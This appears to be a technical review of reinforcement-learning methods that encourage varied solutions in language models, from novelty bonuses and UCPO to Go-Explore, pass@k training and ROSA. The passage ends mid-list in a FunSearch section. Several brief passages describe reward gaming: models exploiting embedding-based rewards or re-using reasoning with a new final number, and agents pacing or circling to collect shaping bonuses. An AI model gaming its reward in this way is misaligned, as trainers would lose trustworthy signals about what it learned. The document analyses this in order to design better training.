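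With restarts on, raising the bonus size γ from 1 to 5 lowered pass@1 to 41.6% and pass@16 to 60.9%, both below plain GRPO. A large bonus can therefore hurt performance even when only correct solutions receive it. At γ = 5, a correct solution's distance from earlier ones can count for more than its correctness, so the update depends mostly on whichever differences the embedding captures.

It is less clear that ExTra produced more methods. Its best diversity result uses embeddings from the MiniLM family, which also supplied the training reward, so a model that had learned to exploit the embeddings would score well on both. The rise in pass@16 is stronger evidence because it depends only on correct answers.

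### Spreading probability over correct answers

The bonuses above increase the reward for novelty but don't specify how varied the finished model's answers should be. Lochab and colleagues start from a target in which the model never gives a wrong answer and gives every correct answer equally often. They justify this target by the worst case. A model that uses the formula 90% of the time and factoring 10% will succeed only 10% of the time if a change in conditions rules out the formula. With an even split, it will succeed 50% of the time whichever method is ruled out.

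Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) turns the target into an objective:

log Z − τ × KL(u, q).

Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q describes how the model divides that probability among correct answers, and u is the even division. The KL term measures how far q is from u, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalises the distance. In practice the method takes the total advantage that GRPO would give to a group's n correct attempts and divides it unevenly. Each attempt's share is

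(1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/qᵢ)/(sum of 1/qⱼ over the correct attempts),

where qᵢ is the attempt's probability relative to the other correct attempts, so an improbable solution gets a larger share.

For the group of eight, suppose that the factoring solution is one third as probable as each correct formula solution. With τ = 0.2, the value that Lochab and colleagues used for their DeepSeek models, factoring gets 30% of the total and each formula solution gets about 23%. The table compares the methods on this group, using bonuses of 0.05 for the formula and 0.30 for factoring in the ExTra column:

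| | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL | Darling | ExTra | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct formula attempt | +1 | +0.2 | +0.14 | +1.05 | +0.93 |
| All three together | +3 | +0.6 | +0.43 | +3.15 | +2.80 |
| Factoring | +1 | +1 | +0.71 | +1.30 | +1.20 |
| Each wrong formula attempt | −1 | −0.2 | −0.29 | −1 | −1 |
| Each wrong unique attempt | −1 | −1 | −0.29 | −1 | −1 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL and Darling reinforce factoring more than the three correct formula solutions combined. ExTra and UCPO still reinforce the formula more in total, so with these settings they would slow the shift toward the formula but not reverse it. When all the attempts succeed, GRPO's advantages are zero. Uniqueness-Aware RL and UCPO only rescale those advantages, so theirs are zero too, but Darling and ExTra can still favour a rare solution.

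In the toy setting where GRPO settled on one of three correct outputs, UCPO kept all three about equally likely. An entropy bonus also kept the outputs varied, but only by making wrong outputs more likely.

With language models, the average results on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75% | 39.71% | 74.81% | 78.27% |
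| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38% | 47.62% | 79.69% | 83.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% | 33.94% | 68.37% | 73.19% |

The two larger models improved at 64 attempts with almost no loss of single-attempt accuracy (pass@1), but the smallest lost two points of pass@1. An existing method that adds an entropy term to the advantage reached 83.12% on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, practically the same as UCPO. UCPO produced more varied solutions, with the share of expressions unique to one correct solution averaging 0.215, compared with about 0.18 for both that method and GRPO.

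UCPO measures rarity by the probability of a text, which depends on wording as well as method. Lochab and colleagues' account of how collapse happens treats each "solution" as a group of texts with the same strategy, but the algorithm treats each text separately. Its target is therefore an even spread over methods only if each method has about the same number of possible wordings. A long-winded use of the formula has many more possible wordings than a terse factoring, so a model that gave every correct text equal probability would mostly produce long-winded solutions, though training with τ = 0.2 presumably stays far from that extreme.

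### Succeeding where a teacher would have chosen differently

Kim and colleagues look for novelty in single tokens instead of whole solutions. Their Rebellious Student method builds on self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the problem and a correct solution, while the student is given only the problem. Self-distillation normally trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. When the student has already solved the problem, Rebellious Student does the reverse and reinforces the tokens to which the teacher assigned lower probabilities.

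For each token in a correct attempt, the method divides the student's probability by the teacher's. If the student gave the word "another" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gave it 0.20, the ratio is 1.5, and at half strength the method multiplies that token's advantage by 1.25. If the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.40, the ratio would be 0.5 and the method would multiply the advantage by 0.75. A cap limits how much any ratio can change the update. Wrong attempts keep their ordinary GRPO advantages.

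The reference set here is a single solution, the one the teacher has seen, and the student gets credit for succeeding with a different approach. If the teacher has seen a solution by factoring, a student that succeeds with the formula gets credit even if it nearly always uses the formula. The words that the student favoured most strongly over the teacher included "wait", "another" and "consider", while the teacher favoured "conclude" and "final". Much of what the method reinforces may therefore be a tendency to keep looking rather than a particular unusual strategy.

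Kim and colleagues also prove a result about an ideal teacher whose only extra information is that the attempt will succeed. The student favours a token more than this teacher does exactly when the token makes success less likely than average. This makes the method look riskier, because reinforcing such tokens means reinforcing risky choices that happened to succeed. The real teacher sees a particular solution, so it may give a token low probability only because the student took another route. The result still explains why the method must exclude failed attempts. When the researchers applied the reversed weights to all attempts, responses kept getting longer, entropy grew without limit, and training collapsed at around step 40.

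With the restriction in place, average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.7% with GRPO to 37.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 35.2% to 39.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. For the post-trained Qwen3-8B, which started out much stronger, it rose only from 70.4% to 72.0%. On the two AIME sets tested with up to 256 attempts, Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way stayed ahead of the GRPO-trained version throughout.

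Where the trained model's predictions clearly differed from the original model's, its top choice was over ten times as likely as a GRPO-trained model's to be a token that the original model had given a probability below 0.001. Kim and colleagues call this genuinely new behaviour, which seems fair for individual tokens, but they did not count how many solution methods the model used.

### Larger models, costly judges and unsolved problems

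The mathematics experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and only Darling's open-ended tests went up to 70 billion. The leading models of 2026 start from much higher accuracy, so more groups contain only correct answers, and several of these methods have no effect on such groups. The small gain for post-trained Qwen3-8B also suggests that results from weak base models may not carry over to stronger models. The researchers did not test the five methods against one another, and their experiments differ too much in models, training problems and numbers of attempts to rank the methods.

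Finding a suitable judge gets harder as models grow. Hu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter judge for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a developer training its strongest model has no larger one to use. Each judge query also contains all eight attempts. Qwen3-8B could write up to 20,480 tokens per attempt, so the judge might have to read more than 160,000 tokens each time a problem came up in training. ExTra's embeddings are far simpler than a judge, but they added about 200 seconds to each training step. UCPO adds almost no time because the probabilities it needs are already available.

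All the mathematics problems in these studies had known answers, and every reward for novelty described here requires at least one correct attempt. If the model never solves a problem, a promising new approach gets no more reward than a hopeless one. Only ExTra's restarts operate in that case, and they rely on low uncertainty, which could lead the model back to familiar approaches when the problem needs a new one.

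## Bonuses for exploration and how to vary them during training

When every attempt at a problem fails, the trainer can still reward the model for trying something it hasn't tried before, in the hope that one of the new attempts will work. Researchers call this reward an exploration bonus, and they used it to train simulated robots and game-playing programs long before they used it to train language models.

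Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO makes a model worse at exploring the problems it can't solve. They compared a training run with the same number of attempts by the untrained model on the same problems. The model in training solved problems faster at first, but in the end had solved fewer than the untrained model. It also tried fewer different answers on the problems it had never solved. GRPO's advantages are zero on those problems, so the narrowing must have spread from the solved ones. An exploration bonus therefore has to offset this narrowing before it can widen the search.

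### Counting visits

The simplest exploration bonus depends on how often the system has been in the same situation before. Song and colleagues apply it to final answers:

bonus = 1/√N,

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. An answer earns 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth time. This works much like the frequency-dependent schedules for pigeons, except that the size of the reward falls with use instead of the chance of getting one.

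Counting whole solutions would be useless because they almost never repeat word for word, but final answers do repeat. Even with many attempts, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a problem on average. Because the bonus counts only final answers and ignores how the model reached them, it can help a model find its first solution to a problem but can't reward a second method that reaches the same answer.

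The plain bonus helped models solve more of the training problems but did not reliably improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it led the models to repeat wrong answers too often. The 1/√N formula comes from problems such as choosing among slot machines, where a second try is informative because payouts vary. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time, but a model still earns a bonus of 0.71 for giving it a second time.

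They tried two remedies. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus, so that an answer the model has given often gets a negative signal. The second ignores history and penalizes an answer for every other attempt in the group that gives the same one, divided by the group size. Take eight wrong attempts at one problem, with a constant of 0.5:

| Wrong answer | Attempts in this group | Times given so far | Plain bonus | Bonus minus 0.5 | Group penalty |
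|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 100 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0 |

The trainer multiplies these figures by a fixed weight and adds them to the GRPO advantages, which are all zero here. Song and colleagues turn off the history-based bonus when every attempt in a group is correct. The advantages are zero in that case too, and subtracting a constant would push the model away from a right answer just because it is familiar. The researchers also exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, because a model could otherwise learn to collect the bonus by ending the same reasoning with a new number.

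The training experiments, each run three times, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting a constant gave the best results on new problems in most settings. The group penalty preserved more variety at the end of training. On unsolved problems, models trained with it gave an average of 5.39 different answers in a group of eight, compared with 4.86 for the history-based bonus and 4.81 for GRPO. On solved problems, the average was about 2.3 for all three methods.

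A model can collect a history-based bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times, and it can avoid the group penalty by giving the same eight answers every time the problem comes up. Song and colleagues suggest that the two approaches complement each other, which seems right, since each discourages the behaviour the other allows.

### Surprise and learning progress

Counts are little use when no two situations are quite alike, as with a robot's camera images. A trainer can instead have a second network predict what the system will observe next, and reward the system when the prediction is wrong:

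bonus = (prediction − outcome)².

When the bonus rewards prediction error, familiar places soon stop earning it because they are easy to predict, so the system moves on to unfamiliar ones. Pathak and colleagues built a well-known version in 2017 that predicts features of the next observation. Burda and colleagues' 2019 version instead predicts the output of a fixed random network, which is harder to predict for unfamiliar inputs.

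Random noise defeats this bonus. In Schmidhuber (2008), *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber recounts that his own first curious systems, from 1990, earned rewards for prediction error. The next year he pointed out that such a system will fix on whatever stays unpredictable, whether because it is random or because the predictor is too weak to learn it. He proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement instead:

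bonus = bits needed to record past observations before learning − bits needed after learning.

A good prediction saves space, because recording an outcome that the predictor gave a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits. Imagine an agent that can watch either of two screens. One shows coin flips and the other alternates between 0 and 1. The predictor starts out guessing on both. It then learns the alternating pattern, raising the probability it gives to the correct next symbol from 50% to 99%, but it can't learn anything about the coin:

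| Probability given to the pattern's next symbol | Pattern: surprise | Pattern: progress since last row | Coin: surprise | Coin: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | – | 1 bit | – |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |

If an agent can watch either a screen of random coin flips or a screen showing a pattern it can learn, a reward for surprise will keep it watching the coin flips forever. With a reward for learning progress, it will watch the pattern until it has learned it and then have no reason to stay at either screen. A count bonus can also keep the agent watching the coin flips if every burst of noise counts as a new situation, so it needs a sensible way to group situations.

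Schmidhuber thinks that progress of this kind explains creativity in general. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that lets an observer record the paths of many falling objects in far fewer bits, so discovering it brings a large reward. A listener gets bored with a song after hearing it ten times in a row, because there is nothing left to learn. Music whose structure seems arbitrary is boring too. The songs that hold a listener's interest have a regularity that the listener doesn't know yet but can learn. On this account, artists and scientists both try to produce data with such regularities.

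This makes value internal to the learner. A new thing is valuable because it improves the learner's ability to compress its experience, whereas the standard definition of creativity needs a separate criterion for value. Schmidhuber admits that most systems also have external problems to solve. He assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help solve them, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

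A reward for progress also encourages an agent to give up on anything that yields no progress for a long time. A short program can generate all the digits of π, but they look random to a simple statistical learner, so it would treat them like the coin. Schmidhuber says he needed hundreds of frustrating attempts to find the geometric rule behind one of his own drawings. An agent rewarded only for recent progress might well have stopped sooner. Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation, because the predictor must be retested on past data after it learns. Schmidhuber lists doing this accurately and with little computation as an unsolved problem.

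### Archives of past behaviour

An ordinary reward can lead a search away from the solution, and researchers call such a reward deceptive. Suppose a simulated robot has to find the exit of a maze, and its reward is higher the closer it gets. If a blind alley ends just behind the wall next to the exit, robots that go there score higher than robots that start along the real route, which at first leads away from the exit.

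Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search drops the distance to the exit altogether. The algorithm runs a population of robot controllers and records where each robot ends up. It then scores each one by

novelty = average distance from its end point to the k nearest end points, in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.

The most novel controllers become the parents of the next generation, with random changes, and some of their end points go into the archive. Robots that stop in the blind alley soon score badly because so many others have stopped there. In the deceptive maze, novelty search reached the exit far more reliably than a search that rewarded closeness to it. A maze has limited room, so a search for new end points must eventually include the exit, but a system searching the space of all possible mathematical arguments could keep producing new nonsense indefinitely.

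Quality-diversity algorithms select for performance as well as diversity. MAP-Elites, the best known, divides possible behaviours into a grid by features that the designer chooses. For walking robots, these might be speed and how much each leg touches the ground. The algorithm picks a stored robot at random, alters it, tests the result and finds which cell it belongs to. It stores the new robot if that cell is empty or if the new robot performs better than the one already there. A slow, limping robot therefore competes only with robots that move in a similar way, not with the fastest walker.

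An archive resembles a lag schedule with no limit on the lag. An end point that the archive never deletes stays familiar for the rest of the search, so rotating through a few sequences, as the pigeons did, would not work.

Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with very rare rewards, uses the archive as a set of places to start from. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier methods failed for two reasons. They forgot how to reach promising places, and the random actions they used for exploring kept them from getting back to those places. Go-Explore repeats four steps:

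1. Choose a game state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it exactly, for example by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there, with random actions if need be.
4. Add any state that falls into a new cell, and replace a stored route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

In the Atari games, the cells came from shrinking each image so that similar-looking screens counted as one. A second phase then trained a policy to imitate the best routes under slightly unpredictable conditions. The average scores were far above the best earlier results under the same test conditions:

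| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |

When the researchers defined cells by the character's position, level and keys instead of the image, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. An earlier version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had averaged 666,474 with similar information. How a new place was defined therefore affected the score far more than any difference between the two versions.

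A simulated robot arm provided a cleaner test of the algorithm. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned nothing until it succeeded. For comparison, Ecoffet and colleagues trained an agent with a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. This agent never found a reward, and after 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore, it had reached only a fraction of the cells. Since both methods used the same definition of novelty, Go-Explore's advantage must have come from returning before exploring. Policies trained on the routes Go-Explore found succeeded in 99% of trials.

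A language model can easily return to an earlier point by continuing from saved text, as ExTra does when it restarts from partial solutions. Deciding which partial solutions are promising is hard, because unfinished proofs, unlike game states, have no score.

### Bonuses that change the best policy

A bonus can speed up learning but still lead a system to learn the wrong behavior. Suppose a robot is three steps from an exit. It loses 1 point per step and gets 10 for reaching the exit, so walking straight there earns 7. The trainer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step toward the exit, which raises the direct route to 16. But a step back still loses only 1 point, while the step forward again now earns 2, so the robot gains 1 point each time it steps back and forth. Doing this ten times before leaving earns 26, and the robot can earn even more by pacing forever and never leaving.

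Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. According to Klassen's lecture slides (2016), the cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets

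bonus for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks when it comes one step later. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the rise in potential. It works like height on a mountain path, where walking in a loop brings you back to the same altitude. If the robot's potential is −3 times its distance from the exit, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3. Every route to the exit then collects a total bonus of 9, however much the robot wanders, so the shortest route is still the best.

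They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best, and that any other added bonus might, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Novelty bonuses generally don't have this form, because they depend on what the system has done before as well as on where it is now. A permanent reward for watching coin flips changes the best policy in the same way as the reward for pacing.

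The theorem also implies that bonuses of the safe form have no effect at all when GRPO trains a language model with one score for each whole solution. With γ = 1, the bonuses in an attempt add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The theorem requires the potential at the end to be zero, so all attempts at a problem get the same total, which GRPO subtracts. A bonus that makes factoring score higher than the formula therefore can't have the safe form.

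Even a bonus that only correct answers can earn may change the best policy. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an unusual correct answer earns another 1. An unusual method that works 60% of the time then earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, more than the 1 earned by a familiar method that always works. If the trainer cuts the bonus to 0.5, the unusual method earns 0.9 on average, and the familiar method is best again.

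This is the main argument for fading out a bonus once the model has had time to find better methods. Go-Explore is an extreme version, with one phase mostly for finding new places and another for scoring well. Fading makes most sense when exploration is only a way to find a good solution. A trainer who wants the finished model to have several methods can't just fade the bonus to zero, because the remaining right-or-wrong reward will start narrowing the model's range of methods again.

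### When to apply the bonus

The easiest schedule keeps the weight of the bonus constant. A count bonus still shrinks under a constant weight, because its size falls as N grows. The trainer can also lower the weight on a timetable, apply the bonus only after a failure, or adjust it to the current success rate. Suppose the full weight is 0.5 and the timetable lowers it steadily to zero over 2,000 updates. The schedules treat an easy problem early in training and a hard one near the end quite differently:

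| Schedule | Update 200, 6 of 8 correct | Update 1,800, none correct |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Falling on a timetable | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only when every attempt fails | 0 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to the failure rate | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The timetable gives most of its bonus for a problem the model can already solve and almost none for the one it can't. Schedules that respond to failure avoid this, but they only work if wrong answers can earn the bonus. Hu, Jia and colleagues combine two schedules in ExTra, applying a novelty bonus to correct solutions throughout but starting restarts only when a whole group fails. Song and colleagues adapt crudely to the success rate by turning off the count bonus when a whole group succeeds. Training only on unsolved problems is similar, but it changes which problems count instead of adding a bonus.

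Success rates from eight attempts are unreliable, so a schedule that reacts to each group will switch on and off partly by chance. A longer memory helps. The method of Liu and colleagues, which penalizes familiar errors, uses the first pass through the data only to fill its record of wrong attempts. After that, a wrong attempt loses

min(α × log(C + 1), β)

from its reward, where C is the number of attempts in its group of similar errors. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and natural logarithms, a group of two costs 0.11 and a group of seven or more costs the maximum of 0.2. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem in every pass, so a common error can reach the maximum almost at once. In practice the penalty mostly separates rare errors from common ones.

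Liu and colleagues added the penalty to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | pass@1, DAPO | pass@1, with penalty | pass@128, DAPO | pass@128, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 52.5% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6% | 56.5% | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1% | 66.7% | 80.2% | 84.6% |

The gain in pass@128 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on two extra problems out of 30 on AIME. The result for Qwen3-8B is more convincing, because pass@128 rose on all five benchmarks.

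They also tested whether sorting the errors mattered. Putting all of a problem's errors into one group gave average results slightly below plain DAPO. Their best way of sorting did better than DAPO on both measures, but two of the four they tried lowered pass@128. Even the best one was rough, agreeing with a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 61% of pairs of errors, compared with 45% for a single group. A long memory therefore seems to help only if the errors in it are grouped reasonably well.

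None of this establishes which schedule is best for a language model. Song and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by testing history-based and group-based bonuses on the same models, but those bonuses differ in what they compare an answer with, not in how their weight changes during training. A proper test would train the same model with the same bonus in three separate runs, keeping the weight constant in one, lowering it over time in another and making it depend on failure in the third. Without such a test, the case for fading the bonus rests mainly on the shaping theorem, which covers which policies are best under a given reward but not how quickly a model will find them.

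### Withholding reward for strategies already found

A trainer can also stop rewarding a strategy entirely once the system has found it. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the games company Electronic Arts, using a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers look for tactics that make the computer-controlled goalkeeper too easy to beat, and they have to look again whenever its behaviour changes. The researchers wanted to train AI players to find these weaknesses automatically.

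Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two shots. In 20 separate runs, nine players learned a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven learned a backhand shot from the right. The new method trains one player until it scores reliably or stops improving. It then records the player's usual type of shot and average shooting position, and starts again with a new player. The new player earns nothing for a shot of the same type taken within two metres of a recorded position. The reward stays fixed while each player learns, which the researchers say makes training more stable than it is with methods that change their measure of diversity during training.

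In the longer of two experiments, the first ten players all found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. Later players failed increasingly often, and only three of the last eleven succeeded. Running all 30 players took 48 hours on one computer. The researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched weaknesses that human testers had already found. This shows that the method can find the weaknesses people would look for, although the developers still had to separate real faults from legitimate ways of scoring.

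The two-metre rule also had gaps. One player learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the excluded circle around their average position, so later players could still earn rewards for those shots. Some players unexpectedly scored without shooting, and the researchers' program at first failed to record these strategies.

This schedule is a lag schedule with unlimited memory and a tolerance of two metres, but each strategy stays with the player that learned it. By contrast, when Hou's trainers stopped rewarding a leap, the same dolphin had to replace it with something else. Like Hou, a single language model would have to learn factoring after the formula stopped earning rewards, and might lose some of its skill with the formula. Training a separate model for each method would avoid that, but it would be far more expensive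 than training a small hockey-playing model, and someone would still have to choose which model to use on a new problem.

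## Rewarding a set of attempts or the single best one

An engineer can try a hundred versions of a program and keep only the fastest. Most training instead raises the average score across attempts, and a novelty bonus only adds to that average. A trainer can also reward what a set of attempts achieves together, or reward mainly the best attempt. Either approach can encourage a model to take varied risks without the trainer having to measure novelty.

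### Why the average is the wrong target for discovery

Suppose two models try to speed up a program, and a test scores each attempt from 0 to 100. The steady model makes the same safe improvement every time and scores 60. The variable model attempts radical redesigns, which score 100 when they work but fail 97% of the time and then score 0. If the engineer keeps the best of k attempts, the steady model still gets 60, while the variable model gets 100 × (1 − 0.97^k) on average:

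| Attempts | Steady model | Variable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3 |
| 10 | 60 | 26 |
| 30 | 60 | 59.9 |
| 100 | 60 | 95 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only for the result in the first row, where the steady model is twenty times better. From 31 attempts on, the variable model is ahead. Even if a redesign worked only once in a thousand tries, a thousand attempts would find it 63% of the time. The steady model's thousandth answer is no better than its first. But the variable model helps only if the engineer can tell which attempt is best, and someone who sees only one answer is better off with the steady model.

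*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as any solution that scores above the best one known. In its example, the fastest known version of a graphics-chip program runs in 2,000 microseconds. Cutting that to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but if the reward is the inverse of the running time, the breakthrough earns only about 5% more than matching the record. Training a model to maximize its average reward therefore does little to favor attempts that risk many failures for a breakthrough.

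### How pass@k training assigns credit

For a problem with a success rate of p, the slope of pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k, with respect to p is

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1).

The second factor is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more success makes a difference. With k = 8, a small rise in a success rate of 1% raises pass@8 about 7.5 times as much as it raises pass@1. The two effects are equal at a success rate of about 26%. At 50%, the effect on pass@8 is a sixteenth of the effect on pass@1.

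According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues were the first to propose training on pass@k with reinforcement learning. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived a more general rule, which gives each attempt in a set a credit of

highest reward in the set − highest reward in the set without that attempt.

An attempt gets 1 if it is the only correct one and 0 otherwise. Training usually produces more than k attempts, so the rule averages an attempt's credit over every possible set of k.

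Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, built the same idea into GRPO. They give each set of k attempts a reward of 1 if it contains a correct one, compute the sets' advantages in the usual way, and then average over the sets that an attempt belongs to. With eight attempts and k = 4, the results are:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Sets that would fail without a given correct attempt | Pass@4 advantage, correct | Pass@4 advantage, wrong | GRPO advantage, correct |
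|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 |
| 2 | 57% | +0.52 | −0.17 | +1.73 |
| 4 | 11% | +0.12 | −0.12 | +1.00 |
| 6 | 0% | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |

The second column counts only the sets that include the attempt. Once six attempts succeed, any four will include a success, so pass@4 training stops updating the model on that problem, while GRPO keeps reinforcing whichever solutions are common. Pass@k training therefore avoids much of what Chen, Zheng and colleagues call overtraining. They also cite an argument by Yu (2025) that pass@k is better as a diagnostic of exploration than as a training objective. One reason to agree is that the signal also disappears when every attempt fails, because no attempt changes the outcome and all the credits are zero.

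The advantages are also smaller than GRPO's, which slows training. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made up for this. The credits in Walder and Karkhanis's rule are never negative, so their average is usually above zero. *On Advantage Estimates* proposes a version whose credits average zero, to make training more stable.

### What pass@k training achieved

Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 16 attempts per problem. They used competition mathematics, programming, and the easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The table compares ordinary training with training on pass@8, averaged over three runs:

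| Model and task | pass@1, ordinary | pass@1, trained on pass@8 | pass@16, ordinary | pass@16, trained on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
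| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and programming, the models lost two to four points of single-attempt accuracy but gained five to eleven points over 16 attempts. On the puzzles, they improved on both measures. Ordinary training had stalled on the puzzles, and Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% when it trained on pass@8. The figure was 25% with an entropy bonus and 22% with Tang and colleagues' version, which has to set k equal to the number of attempts. Because that version has nearly the same objective as pass@8 training, much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over many smaller sets, which makes the estimates less noisy.

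Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then on pass@1. The resulting model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they measured. This is some direct evidence for exploring first and consolidating later, although they tested only one switch at one point in training.

Chen, Qin and colleagues used the same order on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. Their pass@1 results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

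| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Pass@1 only | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| Pass@k only | 17.9% | 44.5% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% | 46.8% |

Much of the smaller model's gain came from cryptography puzzles, where it scored 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after the two stages. The larger model reached 95.8% on them with ordinary training. Pass@k training apparently helped the smaller model get past a point where it was stuck, help that the larger model hardly needed.

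Tolerance for errors in general doesn't explain the gains from pass@k training, which tolerates a wrong attempt if it belongs to a successful set. Chen, Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly giving some wrong attempts the reward for a right one. Performance fell, and it fell further as the share of false rewards grew.

### Variety as a response to an uncertain reward

Pass@k training helps a model find a first solution but gives it no reason to learn a second. A model that always solves quadratics with the formula has a perfect pass@k. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for any single reward function, some policy that always gives the same answer is among the best. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), makes the reward function itself uncertain. Its main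 version maximises

the average, over possible reward functions R, of the highest R among n attempts.

Suppose a teacher accepts either only the quadratic formula or only factoring, with equal probability, and a student doesn't know which. If she submits one solution, she has a 50% chance of success with either method. If she submits two and the teacher counts the better one, using the formula twice still gives her 50%. Choosing a method at random each time gives her 75%, because she fails only when both solutions use the method the teacher rejects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would score every mix of methods at 50%, because it would average the reward over both possibilities before comparing policies.

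If some teachers are more likely than others, the best policy uses the methods they want more often. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the teacher wants the formula. With two attempts, the best policy uses the formula 80% of the time. With eight, the share falls to about 55%, because at least one attempt will almost certainly use the formula anyway, and the rarer request needs more of the attempts. A trainer can thus control the mix of methods through the probabilities and the number of attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues prove these results for the case where each reward function accepts exactly one answer and no two accept the same one.

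They then trained a model on mathematics with four reward functions, each of which accepted only correct answers within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training on the combined reward produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate. In another experiment, eight simulated judges each rewarded a particular answer to a problem, but only six, three or one of the eight rewarded the correct answer. The model wasn't told which judges to trust. ROSA handled the errors better than both ordinary training and methods that lower the reward when the judges disagree.

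ROSA avoids one weakness of diversity bonuses, which can rank a varied but less accurate policy above a more accurate one. But a trainer has to supply the reward functions, so the model learns to vary in ways that somebody anticipated. To keep both the formula and factoring, for example, the trainer would need a reward function for each. A third method she hadn't thought of would earn nothing from either. ROSA is therefore better suited to handling uncertainty about what people want than to finding methods nobody has described.

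### Generating, scoring and keeping programs

A search for the best solution doesn't have to train the model at all. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a language model with fixed weights to write programs:

1. A person supplies a scoring program and a simple starting version of the function to improve.
2. FunSearch picks high-scoring functions from its archive, puts them in a prompt, and asks the model for a better one.
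3. A computer runs the new function and scores the result.
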